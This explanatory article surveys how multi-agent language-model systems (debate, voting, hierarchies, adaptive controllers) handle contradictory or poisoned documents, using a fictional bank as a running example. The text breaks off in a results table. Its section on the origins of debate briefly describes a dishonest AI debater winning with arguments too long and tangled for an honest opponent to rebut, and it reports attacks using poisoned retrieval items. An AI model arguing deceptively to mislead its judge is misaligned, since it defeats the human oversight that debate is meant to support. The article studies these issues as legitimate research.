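# Debate, voting, hierarchy and adaptive control: how groups of language models handle contradictory inputs

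## Contradictory inputs and five ways to coordinate models

A multi-agent system is a program that calls a large language model several times, gives each call its own instructions and input, and combines the results. Each model instance is called an agent. The agents can debate, answer separately and vote, work as a team of equals, report to a supervising model, or run under a controller that switches between these methods. With any of these methods, the system has to produce an output even when its inputs contradict each other.

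*When Stress Becomes Signal* (De la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez, 2026) describes a stress test of multi-agent systems in which agents were asked for a risk rating and a list of remedies for Banco Norte, a fictional retail bank in Spain. In the file on the bank, its liquidity coverage ratio is 104%, which means that its cash and easily sold assets slightly exceed what it would expect to pay out over thirty days of stress. Regulators require 100%. If two passages were added to the file, one stating that the bank's liquidity is ample and the other that it is short, the file would become a contradictory input, meaning one that contains claims that cannot all be true as stated.

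### Why two passages disagree

The right answer depends on what caused the conflict. Suppose first that one passage is false. The bank's regulatory filing gives the ratio as 104%, and a blog gives it as 64% because the blogger copied the wrong bank's figure. The system should reject the 64% and keep it out of the rating. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, made documents like this blog to test systems that search for documents before they answer. They replaced the correct answer in retrieved text with a plausible wrong one, so the false document reads as smoothly as the true ones.

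Suppose instead that "Banco Norte" could mean either a banking group or its Spanish subsidiary, and that the group has plenty of cash while the subsidiary has little. Both passages are then true. This is an ambiguous input, a question or reference with more than one valid reading, and the system should report both answers and say which reading each belongs to. Wang, Prasad and colleagues use Michael Jordan's birth year as an example. The basketball player was born in 1963, a professor of the same name was born in 1956, and a doctored document gives 1998. The system should keep the first two dates and reject the third, so it can't simply pick one answer or accept them all.

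Figures can also conflict because one is older than the other. The ratio might have been 138% in the second quarter of 2024 and 104% in the fourth quarter of 2025, with the dates missing from the text. Here the system should date both figures and base the rating on the later one. It should still report the older figure, since a bank supervisor would want to know about a fall of 34 percentage points. De la Chica and colleagues mixed reporting periods in this way in some of their prompts.

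The last kind of conflict arises inside the system. The file contains only the 104% figure, but the agent that summarises the funding tables writes 140%. The next agent then receives a summary in which liquidity is ample and a file in which it is thin. A single call can also misread a file, but it doesn't pass the error to another agent. Plausibility doesn't help much in choosing between the two numbers, because 140% is an ordinary ratio. Someone has to trace the 140% back to the file and find that nothing there supports it, which is possible only if the system has kept the link between claim and source.

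All four cases look alike in the text, with "ample" in one place and "short" in another. The system therefore has to work out the cause before it can choose the remedy, and a wrong guess does harm. For instance, putting a date on the blogger's mistaken 64% makes it look like a figure that was once correct for the bank.

### Banco Norte under each arrangement

The table sets out the five arrangements, with debate in its two versions, next to the single call that serves as their baseline.

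| Arrangement | What each agent receives | Who settles the answer | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call baseline | The whole file | The one model | 1 |
| Ensemble | The whole file, and no other agent's answer | A vote count, or a model that merges the answers | 3 with a vote, 4 with a merging model |
| Debate by peer revision | The whole file, then the other agents' answers | The agents, or a vote on their final answers | 6 for three agents that answer and revise once |
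| Debate with assigned sides | The whole file and a side to argue | An arbiter that reads the arguments | 3 |
| Flat team | A share of the work and everyone's messages | Nobody by rank; the team needs a rule | 8 for four agents over two rounds |
| Hierarchy | One field of risk each | A supervising model that reads the reports | 5 |
| Adaptive control | Whatever the current method gives it | The controller, through the method it picks | 4 or more |

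The counts for the baseline, the four-call ensemble, the assigned sides, the hierarchy and adaptive control come from de la Chica and colleagues. The others are the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds. The number of calls can be much higher in practice, because an agent that searches and uses tools calls its model again at every step. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) calculate how the total grows when each agent may take up to *k* steps. One agent makes on the order of *k* calls, and *n* independent agents make *nk*. If the *n* agents debate for *d* rounds, they make *dnk* calls. If a supervisor directs them for *r* rounds, the agents make *rnk* calls and the supervisor makes another *r*.

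In the single-call baseline, one model has both passages in front of it and writes the rating. Nothing checks the result.

An ensemble puts the same file before three analysts who never communicate. Say they return "moderate", "moderate" and "high". A majority vote returns "moderate", and needs no further model call to do so. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, define the rule for *m* sampled answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ as

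$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The sum counts how many samples gave the answer *a*, and the rule returns the answer with the highest count. The winner doesn't need a majority. If five agents split two, one, one and one, the answer with two votes wins. The rule compares only final answers, not the reasoning behind them, so it needs a fixed set of possible answers, such as a rating scale. Two risk reports in free prose will almost never match word for word, so developers instead use an aggregator, a model that reads the separate outputs and writes one combined answer. Unlike a vote count, an aggregator can detect that the "high" rating rests on a blog.

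In debate by peer revision, the analysts read each other's answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, first have each agent answer alone. They then paste the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt, ask for an updated response, and repeat. Nothing guarantees that the agents will agree, but the ChatGPT-based agents usually did, and Du and colleagues found them rather "agreeable". Debates lasted longer when the prompt told agents to treat the others' views as "additional advice" than when it asked for an update based on those views.

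Wang, Prasad and colleagues instead give each agent only one document, so one agent would have Banco Norte's filing and another the blog. An aggregator reads all the answers and writes a provisional answer with an explanation, which goes back to every agent for the next round. The exchange stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. Four documents therefore require at most fifteen calls. This way, a claim that appears in only one document still has an agent to argue for it, but the agent with the blog never reads the filing and has to judge it from the aggregator's explanation.

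The other version of debate assigns the sides in advance. In the bank study, an optimist argues that Banco Norte is safe, a pessimist argues that it is not, and an arbiter writes the verdict. The optimist will argue that liquidity is ample whatever it might have concluded by itself, so the arbiter can learn only from the two sides' arguments, not from the fact that they disagree. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of 141 papers, that fixed sides can impose a conflict that the task does not contain. They also restrict "debate" to discussions in which agents can oppose one another over several rounds, and a single statement from each side hardly meets that definition.

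In a flat team, several agents exchange messages with no agent in charge. For Banco Norte, four agents might divide the file into credit, market, liquidity and operational risk and post their findings to one another. Each agent has a one-way channel to each of the other three, twelve in all, so the mistaken 140% reaches three agents at once, and any of them may question it. The flat team becomes a debate if the agents start to argue over the same question, but Motger and colleagues would not count it as one if they only pass findings along.

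A hierarchy can use the same four specialists, but they report to a supervising model, which assigns the work and combines or checks the results. The contradiction about liquidity falls within one specialist's field. If that specialist resolves it without reporting it, the supervisor receives the line "liquidity: ample" with no sign of the conflict. Designers decide case by case whether the supervisor also has the file, which it needs to trace the claim back.

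Under adaptive control, called "meta-adaptive" in some papers, a controller monitors signals such as disagreement or incoherence and changes the method in response. In the bank study's version, the controller checks the result of the three-call debate and can require a stricter synthesis if the answer has lost coherence or mixed up dates. A more limited form appears in 4.0% of the surveyed debate systems, which typically try to reach a collective decision first and use a judge only after a tie or a failure to agree.

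### The same words for different things

Papers on these systems use the same terms for different structures. In the bank study, the "flat" system is the single call, with no team, whereas Kim and colleagues use "flat" for a structure without a supervisor. They use "centralized" for a hierarchy in which a supervisor directs the other agents over several rounds. The "centralized aggregator" described by Wang, Prasad and colleagues summarises a debate without directing any agents.

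Papers use "consensus" even less consistently. In the bank study, a "consensus builder" merges the reports of three analysts who have not communicated with each other. Kim and colleagues use the term for peer debate, while Motger and colleagues use it for deliberation that continues until the agents are unanimous. In the 2022 voting method, the "most consistent" answer is just the most common one. Kim and colleagues' "independent" system joins its agents' outputs end to end without comparing them, although its name suggests a voting ensemble. Given Banco Norte's file, it could return both "ample" and "short" in the same report.

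### Where the methods came from

Debate began as a proposal for training safe AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to help people supervise systems whose work they could not judge directly. Two agents each give an answer and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the winner. Each agent gains only what the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the judge need not master the whole subject. For example, if one agent claims that a bank is liquid and the other points to a funding gap, further replies narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check. The paper supports the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time can directly check only answers that come with a short proof (the class NP). With optimal debaters, that judge can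 settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most theorists believe is far larger. The debates were meant for training, and the trained agent could afterwards answer without debating. But by 2020, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Barnes and Christiano had found that a debater on the wrong side could build an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent had no short rebuttal.

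Voting among samples of one model came in 2022, when Wang, Wei and colleagues drew forty answers per question from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM and returned the most frequent. They named the method self-consistency, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it as parallel samples with no interaction. Debate between model instances followed in May 2023. Du and colleagues introduced peer revision, and Liang and colleagues, in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), had agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge managed the exchange. Liang and colleagues worried that a model reviewing its own work stops producing new ideas once it is confident in an answer. Debate had been proposed in 2018 to help a weak judge supervise strong agents, but by 2023 it was used to get a better answer from several copies of one model without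 human involvement.

### How debates end

Most of the systems in the survey by Motger and colleagues follow the 2023 pattern. The survey covers 151 designs from papers collected up to July 2025, and 78.1% of the designs use a GPT model. Some debates run for a fixed number of rounds, while others continue until the agents agree, usually up to a set limit. The agents choose the final answer collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge chooses it in 39.1%.

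Only 97 of the designs state a rule for reaching the final answer. Of these, 46.4% take a majority vote, 20.6% require unanimity, and 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments and write a conclusion. Another 10.3% score the candidate answers, 5.2% weight the votes (by the agents' stated confidence, for example), and 4.1% average the agents' numbers.

These rules suit questions with one correct answer, such as the mathematics and logic problems that make up many of the survey's tasks. They suit the Banco Norte case less well. Averaging the filing's 104% with the blogger's 64% gives 84%, a figure that appears in no document and puts the bank below the legal minimum. When the name is ambiguous, a majority vote keeps either the group or the subsidiary and drops the other, unless some agents had already included both in their answers. Requiring unanimity has the same limit. A judge that writes its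 conclusion in prose can give both answers if its instructions allow it.

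## The case for debate

The rules that end a debate apply only to the agents' final answers. Supporters of debate care more about the discussion before that point. They argue that it brings out the reasons behind a conflict, so the system can settle it on the evidence instead of by counting how many agents gave each answer.

Suppose three analysts rate Banco Norte after reading both the filing, which gives a ratio of 104%, and the blog, which gives 64%. Their ratings alone show only that they disagree. Once they have to explain their ratings to one another, one cites the filing and another the blog, and they end up debating which source to trust. Discussion could also save an answer that few agents hold. If three websites copy the blogger's mistake, 64% appears in more documents, but an agent with the filing can point out that all three sites trace back to one blog. An agent that insists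 on 64% also has to say where the number came from, which exposes the weak source. Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on much the same expectation in 2018 when they claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) value debate for its transcripts, which preserve wrong candidates and changes of answer that a single final answer would hide. They stage debates on questions where a retrieved text may contradict what a model learned in training. A weak model proposes answers, a stronger critic checks them, and a judge of intermediate strength decides when to stop. They then train the weak model to give the correct candidates and avoid the incorrect ones, after which it answers without debating. Because debates can also move from a correct answer to a wrong one, they keep a separate category of training example for those cases.

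Discussion can't help if the agents never see the conflict. Many systems give their agents a shared memory that returns one winning fact for each query and drops the rest. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) instead passed the whole ranked set of conflicting claims to the debate. This raised F1 by 0.340 at equal cost, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.267 to 0.414. (F1 runs from 0 to 1; it rewards a system for finding correct answers and penalises it for adding incorrect ones.) Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122 poisoned items. The F1 gain depended heavily on retrieval. It was only 0.084 when an early limit in the test software kept three quarters of the planted contradictions out of reach. Both versions of the system debated, so the experiment supports showing conflicts to a debate but doesn't test whether a single call would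 have used the same list equally well.

### One agent per document

Wang, Prasad and colleagues apply debate to contradictory documents in MADAM-RAG, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system that gives each agent a single document. In their Michael Jordan example, documents 1 to 3 give birth years of 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor and 1998 in a doctored biography. Document 4 covers the player's college career and gives no birth year.

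1. Each agent receives the question and one document. It answers alone and explains its reasoning, so the four answers are 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown".
2. The aggregator reads the answers and explanations, but not the documents. It lists every answer it considers correct and explains the choice. Its prompt includes the Jordan case as a worked example.
3. Each agent reads its own document again together with the aggregator's text, and may change its answer. The agent with the doctored biography can now learn that another document gives 1963 for the same man.
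4. The aggregator merges the new answers, and the cycle repeats until no agent changes its answer or three rounds have passed. The aggregator's latest answer becomes the output.

Giving each document its own agent helps even before any discussion, because document order can sway a model that reads several documents in one prompt. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open-weight models on the same two health documents, one correct and one contradicting it, in both orders. Reversing the order lowered every model's accuracy and changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the predictions. An agent with one document doesn't have this problem, although the aggregator still has to read the agents' answers in some order.

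### RAMDocs and the main results

To test the system, Wang, Prasad and colleagues made RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions whose documents mix ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant text. They took the questions from AmbigDocs, an earlier dataset about different people or things that share a name. The average question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a false one and 1.08 are irrelevant.

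Under the strict exact-match score, an output counts only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. For Michael Jordan, "1963 and 1956" earns the point, while "1963" alone and "1998" both earn nothing. A system can therefore get most of the individual answers right and still score poorly.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues also used 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs itself, where the system must give all the valid answers, and 1,000 from FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is correct. They compared MADAM-RAG with three alternatives. In the first, the model answered from memory, without documents. The second put all the documents in a single prompt, along with the same Jordan example that the aggregator gets. The third was Astute RAG, an earlier method in which the model writes passages from memory, sorts these and the retrieved passages into groups whose members agree,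 and compares the answers the groups support. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | Dataset | No documents | One prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG | Lead over best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | FaithEval | 26.70 | 27.30 | 37.10 | 43.10 | 6.00 |
| Llama3.3-70B | AmbigDocs | 4.30 | 54.20 | 46.80 | 58.20 | 4.00 |
| Llama3.3-70B | RAMDocs | 5.80 | 32.60 | 31.80 | 34.40 | 1.80 |
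| Qwen2.5-72B | FaithEval | 26.40 | 38.50 | 44.60 | 57.70 | 13.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | AmbigDocs | 1.80 | 41.20 | 39.80 | 52.70 | 11.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | RAMDocs | 4.20 | 20.60 | 20.80 | 26.40 | 5.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FaithEval | 31.00 | 21.00 | 34.00 | 38.50 | 4.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AmbigDocs | 1.00 | 51.50 | 15.00 | 63.00 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RAMDocs | 2.50 | 25.00 | 13.00 | 28.00 | 3.00 |

MADAM-RAG scores highest in all nine rows, which is good evidence that the method as a whole helps these three models, all released in 2024. The FaithEval results fit the argument for debate particularly well. GPT-4o-mini scored lower with all the documents in one prompt (21.00) than with no documents (31.00), because the false ones misled it. With MADAM-RAG it scored 38.50.

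But the leads are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. For Llama, Wang, Prasad and colleagues report gains of up to 11.40 points on AmbigDocs and 15.80 on FaithEval, but both figures come from comparisons with the weaker of the two methods that read documents. Against the stronger one, the gains are 4.00 and 6.00 points. On RAMDocs, the dataset closest to the problem of mixed conflicts, Llama's lead of 1.80 points amounts to nine questions out of 500. Both scores have a standard error of about two points, so this result, taken alone, could easily be chance. Even the best system fails on about two thirds of the questions.

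### Uneven evidence and added misinformation

Two further tests, both with Llama, help show whether a system keeps an answer that fewer documents support. In the first, Wang, Prasad and colleagues used 200 RAMDocs questions with two valid answers and no false documents. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, both document-reading baselines tended to drop the less-supported answer, and the single prompt's score fell by up to 8%. MADAM-RAG's score changed less. One would expect this if every document has an agent to report it, regardless of how many documents support the other answer.

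In the second test, each of the two valid answers had one supporting document, and the researchers added one, two or three documents supporting a false answer. The single prompt and Astute RAG each lost 46% as false documents were added. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it was the highest at every level of misinformation.

It's less clear how the system recognised the false answer. The false documents read as smoothly as the true ones, and the number of documents supporting an answer didn't indicate whether it was true. A model could have rejected the false answer because it remembered the right one from training. The models did remember some answers, since they scored between 26.40% and 31.00% on FaithEval without documents. Banco Norte is fictional, so no model could remember its liquidity ratio. On a private file like that, debate would have to rely on the evidence in the documents, and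 these tests don't show how much of its success would carry over.

### How much the discussion adds

Wang, Prasad and colleagues also ran Llama with and without the aggregator, for one, two and three rounds. In the runs without it, they joined the agents' answers together. On RAMDocs, adding the aggregator in the first round, before any agent had learned anything from another, raised F1 (here on a scale of 0 to 100) from 59.79 to 68.63. Without the aggregator, two more rounds of revision raised F1 by only 3.62 points.

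With the aggregator in place, precision on RAMDocs (the share of the system's answers that were correct) rose from 67.41 in the first round to 68.57 in the third, while recall (the share of valid answers that it found) tended to fall slightly. The debate itself therefore added about a point of precision on this dataset, and most of the improvement came from merging independent answers once, as an ensemble with an aggregator does. Wang, Prasad and colleagues consider the gain in precision worth the loss of recall, because a false answer can do more harm than a missing one.

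Revision helped much more on FaithEval, where accuracy without the aggregator rose by 21.10 points between the first and third rounds. The difference makes sense, since FaithEval questions have only one correct answer. If the agent with a false document doesn't withdraw its answer, the joined output contains a false claim and fails. On an ambiguous question, an agent with a valid minority answer should keep it, and revision gives it a chance to drop that answer by mistake.

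The accuracy figures in this ablation seem inconsistent. Wang, Prasad and colleagues write that the aggregator raised first-round accuracy from 30.00 to 37.80, apparently on RAMDocs. But the full system scores only 34.40 on RAMDocs after three rounds, so the figures look more like results for FaithEval, where it scores 43.10. Yet if the agents without an aggregator started at 30.00 on FaithEval and gained 21.10, they finished at 51.10, well above the full system. The F1 and precision figures for RAMDocs are a safer basis for judging the aggregator.

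### A debate through an intermediary

Agents in MADAM-RAG read the aggregator's summary instead of one another's responses, unlike agents in the peer revision that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) formalises. The aggregator doesn't assign any work, but it controls what every agent learns about the others, so the design is partly a hierarchy. *CortexDebate* (2025) describes a similar design in ChatEval, also called debate, where an extra model summarises each round and every agent receives the summary before the next.

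A summary can lose the fact that would have settled the matter. Document 4 in the Jordan example records that the player won a college championship in 1982, so he can't have been born in 1998, as the doctored biography claims. The agent that reads Document 4 mentions the championship but answers "unknown" because the document contains no birth year. The aggregator then dismisses this response as useless and rejects 1998 simply because Document 1 gives 1963. It reaches the right answer without using the best evidence for it.

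*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that this difficulty is general. Claims can be compatible in every pair and still be impossible together. Suppose one document puts Banco Norte's liquid assets at €104 million, another puts its expected outflows at €100 million, and a third gives the ratio of assets to outflows as 140%. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. An agent with only one of the documents has no reason to object, and the aggregator will miss the conflict unless it receives all three numbers.

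He and colleagues therefore ask a model to judge groups of claims together. Their procedure narrows a conflict to a minimal group of claims that can't all be true, then deletes as few claims as possible to resolve every conflict it has found. It kept substantially more valid claims than a model that judged the whole set at once, including on material derived from RAMDocs. They score which claims survive rather than which answers a system gives, so their results can't be compared with MADAM-RAG's.

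Agents can also share evidence more directly. In the biomedical question-answering system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), each agent starts with three random documents, keeps the ones it finds useful and draws others in later rounds. Each agent also sees all the others' opinions. If another agent cites evidence it hasn't seen, it has to weigh the claim against its own documents. The model that writes the final answer gets all the documents and a summary of the debate, so it can check claims against their sources, which MADAM-RAG's aggregator can't do.

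MADAM-RAG also puts little pressure on agents to justify unsupported claims. Its agents are told to answer from their document and the other agents' responses and to explain their reasoning step by step, but not to look for errors. In the main experiments of *When Debate Helps* (2026), by contrast, each agent has to write a note on the most important agreement or disagreement that affects correctness before it answers again. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater defends an assigned answer but is told to expose decisive errors on either side and to accept valid points. An agent with the blogger's 64% would face a much harder test under either set of instructions.

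### The missing comparisons

MADAM-RAG differs from the single prompt by giving each agent one document and letting the agents revise their answers. The study has no baseline that separates these two effects, which would require keeping the one-document agents and merging their first answers by a vote. The first-round results with the aggregator come closest, and on RAMDocs, further discussion adds little to them.

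A plain majority vote would be a poor baseline for debate on most RAMDocs questions, because it keeps only one of the valid answers. A fairer rule might keep every answer with at least one supporting document, or with support above some threshold. On FaithEval, where each question has one correct answer, a majority vote would be enough. Comparing debate with voting would be worthwhile because later work on questions with fixed answers has attributed most of debate's gains to the vote.

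MADAM-RAG also makes more model calls than the single prompt. With 5.53 documents on average, it makes about six and a half calls per round and up to about twenty per question, while the single prompt makes one. With the same number of calls, a single-prompt system could read the whole file up to about twenty times and combine the results, but Wang, Prasad and colleagues didn't include one. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reviews comparisons from other tasks and finds that no method is consistently best. In several of them, debate did not reliably beat a well-prompted single model or repeated independent samples. When methods were compared at equal budgets, debate or aggregation did better at some budget levels, and voting over one model's samples did better at others.

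It's also possible to weigh reasons without any discussion. Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, object that free debate makes it hard to trace how the group reached its decision. They have three small models independently write arguments for and against a claim, and then further arguments for and against those. GPT-4o-mini gives each argument a score between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines the scores. If a claim starts at $v_0$, and its supporting and attacking arguments have combined strengths $v_s$ and $v_a$, its final strength is

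$$s = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \ge v_s \\ v_0 + (1 - v_0)\,(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_a < v_s \end{cases}$$

Two arguments on the same side with strengths *a* and *b* have a combined strength of *a* + *b* − *ab*. For example, the claim that Banco Norte is short of liquidity might start with a score of 0.5. If the filing counts against it with a strength of 0.9, and three copies of the blog count for it with a strength of 0.2 each, the copies combine to 0.488 and the claim ends at 0.294. The system rejects the claim because its score is below 0.5. One good source has outweighed three poor ones, as supporters of debate want, and anyone can check the calculation. However, the result depends on a model giving the blog a low score.

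Ng and colleagues found that this method significantly outperformed debates with assigned sides between pairs of the same small models on three sets of 500 true-or-false claims. The claims came from general-knowledge and medical questions, without contradictory documents, so the result weakens the general case for debate more than it weakens the case for MADAM-RAG.

### Later tests on conflicting documents

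Stronger models than the three in the MADAM-RAG study also struggled with contradictory documents. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, 2026) tested whether models could group the conflicting answers found in long, real web pages, cover all of them and give the reasons for each. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both fell well short. Those models date from the first half of 2025, so it is uncertain how much the strongest models of late 2026 would struggle.

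*X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) keeps the one-agent-per-document design but removes the debate. Each agent extracts an answer from its document, and a repair step searches the text again if the extraction fails. Fixed rules then group matching answers. The system gives a direct answer if there is one group, reports the conflict if there are several, and abstains if there are none. Kang and colleagues tested it on 300 examples derived from RAMDocs, with documents in Chinese and English. They used only Qwen2.5-7B, which is about a tenth the size of the Qwen model in the original study.

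The one-document agents initially answered 96.67% of the examples correctly, against 87.00% for a single prompt and 89.00% for a single prompt that sorted the documents by language. But a simple program that searched for phrases such as "the answer is" scored 100% without calling a model, so the documents were too formulaic to test much. Kang and colleagues rewrote them without those phrases and ran the test again on 100 examples. This time the phrase-matching program scored zero, the one-document agents scored 30.00%, and the two single-prompt baselines scored 65.00% and 68.00%.

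The agents had failed to extract the answers. When Kang and colleagues supplied the correct answer for each document and left the grouping rules unchanged, the system scored 100%. Separating the documents therefore carries a risk, because an agent that misreads its document can't fall back on another. The design still gave unsupported answers less often than the single prompts did, in 5% of cases against 19% and 30%. In a debate, an agent that had missed the answer could reread its document after learning what the others had found. That might recover some of the missed answers, but Kang and colleagues didn't test a second round.

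## The case for independent answers and a vote

Agents in an ensemble answer once, without seeing each other's responses, so they can't pass on errors or talk each other out of correct answers. The calls can also run at the same time. The main argument for voting is that when agents make mistakes independently, the correct answers usually outnumber the mistakes.

### What a vote amplifies

Suppose three analysts must say whether Banco Norte meets the legal minimum for liquidity. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each analyst alone.

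If the file also contains the blog's mistaken 64%, and this misleads the analysts so often that each is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. The majority is then right 35.2% of the time, less often than any one analyst. In both cases, adding analysts widens the gap between the majority and a single analyst.

| Each agent is right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 |
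|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

A vote amplifies whichever answer the input makes most likely, whether it is right or wrong. With two options, the right answer needs a probability above 50%, but with more options it only has to be more likely than each wrong one. If 40% of analysts would pick the correct level on a four-level risk scale, and 20% would pick each of the others, a large enough vote will almost always return the correct level.

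Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, turn this into a theorem. Take *N* independent agents and *K* possible answers, and let Δ be the margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If *N* > *K*/Δ², then

$$P(\text{vote is correct}) \ge 1 - e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, - 1\right)^2}$$

On the four-level scale above, Δ is 0.2, so the theorem applies only to ensembles of more than 100 agents. With 1,000 agents, it guarantees a correct result at least 99.1% of the time. It is of little use for small ensembles, because with five agents and four options the margin would have to exceed 0.89. For agents that are each right with a probability *p* above one half, Choi and colleagues prove a second bound, 1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²), which holds for any number of agents. This bound is very conservative. For three analysts who are each right 70% of the time,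 it guarantees a correct vote only 21.3% of the time, while the true figure is 78.4%. Both theorems require the correct answer to be the most likely one from the start, and a misleading document can make a wrong answer more likely.

### When models make the same mistake

The calculation also assumes that the analysts err independently. Three samples from one model don't fully meet this condition, because they all read the same file. *Odds Law* (2026) treats everything the voters have in common as a single random factor *S*, and writes *p*(*S*) for the chance that a voter is right once *S* is known. On a two-way question, as the number of voters *n* grows,

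$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{majority wrong}) = P\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A misleading document is one such factor. Suppose four files in five are clean, and each analyst is right about those 70% of the time. The fifth contains a misleading passage, and each analyst is right about it 40% of the time. The average analyst is then right 64% of the time. A very large vote would get almost all the clean files right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy would be about 80%. If errors were fully independent, a vote that large would almost never fail. Adding analysts can't remove the remaining 20% of errors, because each new analyst reads the same misleading passage.

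Correlation also reduces the value of each extra vote. If the average correlation between voters is γ, then *n* of them carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Researchers have measured much higher correlations between different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.391, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent evaluations.

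*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the formula above, the three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. But the paper reports that the correlation between human forecasters is usually only 0.1 to 0.3.

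An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts these effective numbers into accuracy. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$P(\text{majority correct}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{p - 1/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives their vote an accuracy of about 90%. If the nine are equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, the accuracy is about 74%, and most of the gain over a single judge is lost.

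Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Such agreement hurts a vote most, because a shared wrong answer can outnumber the right one. On the first leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. This suggests that the remaining mistakes may become more alike as models improve.

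Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even closer agreement among more recent models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, they gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%.

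Manrique and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that voting doesn't help. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote scored almost ten points higher. It beat eleven of the models and lost to the best four, but a user would have to know in advance which four those were.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group knows the answers but no unsupervised way of combining the models' answers can recover this knowledge. That figure means very little, because with four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

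If developers already know which model is best for a task, adding weaker ones usually won't help. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a vote of three models beat its strongest member in only 9.98% of the possible ensembles. That comparison favours the single model somewhat, because the researchers chose the strongest member using scores on the same questions.

### Debate against a vote on the first answers

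Correlated errors limit how much voting helps, but they aren't a reason to prefer debate. Debating agents usually come from the same model and read the same question, so their errors can be correlated too. Many debates also end in a vote, so the useful comparison is between a vote taken before the discussion and one taken after it.

Choi and colleagues made this comparison with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama3.1-8B, both small models from 2024. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They counted the agents' first answers for the voting result, and ran debates of two, three and five rounds. Each agent reads all the others' answers in decentralized debate, but only its neighbours' in sparse debate. In centralized debate, a central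 agent combines the answers and writes the updated response in each round. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-call baseline | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
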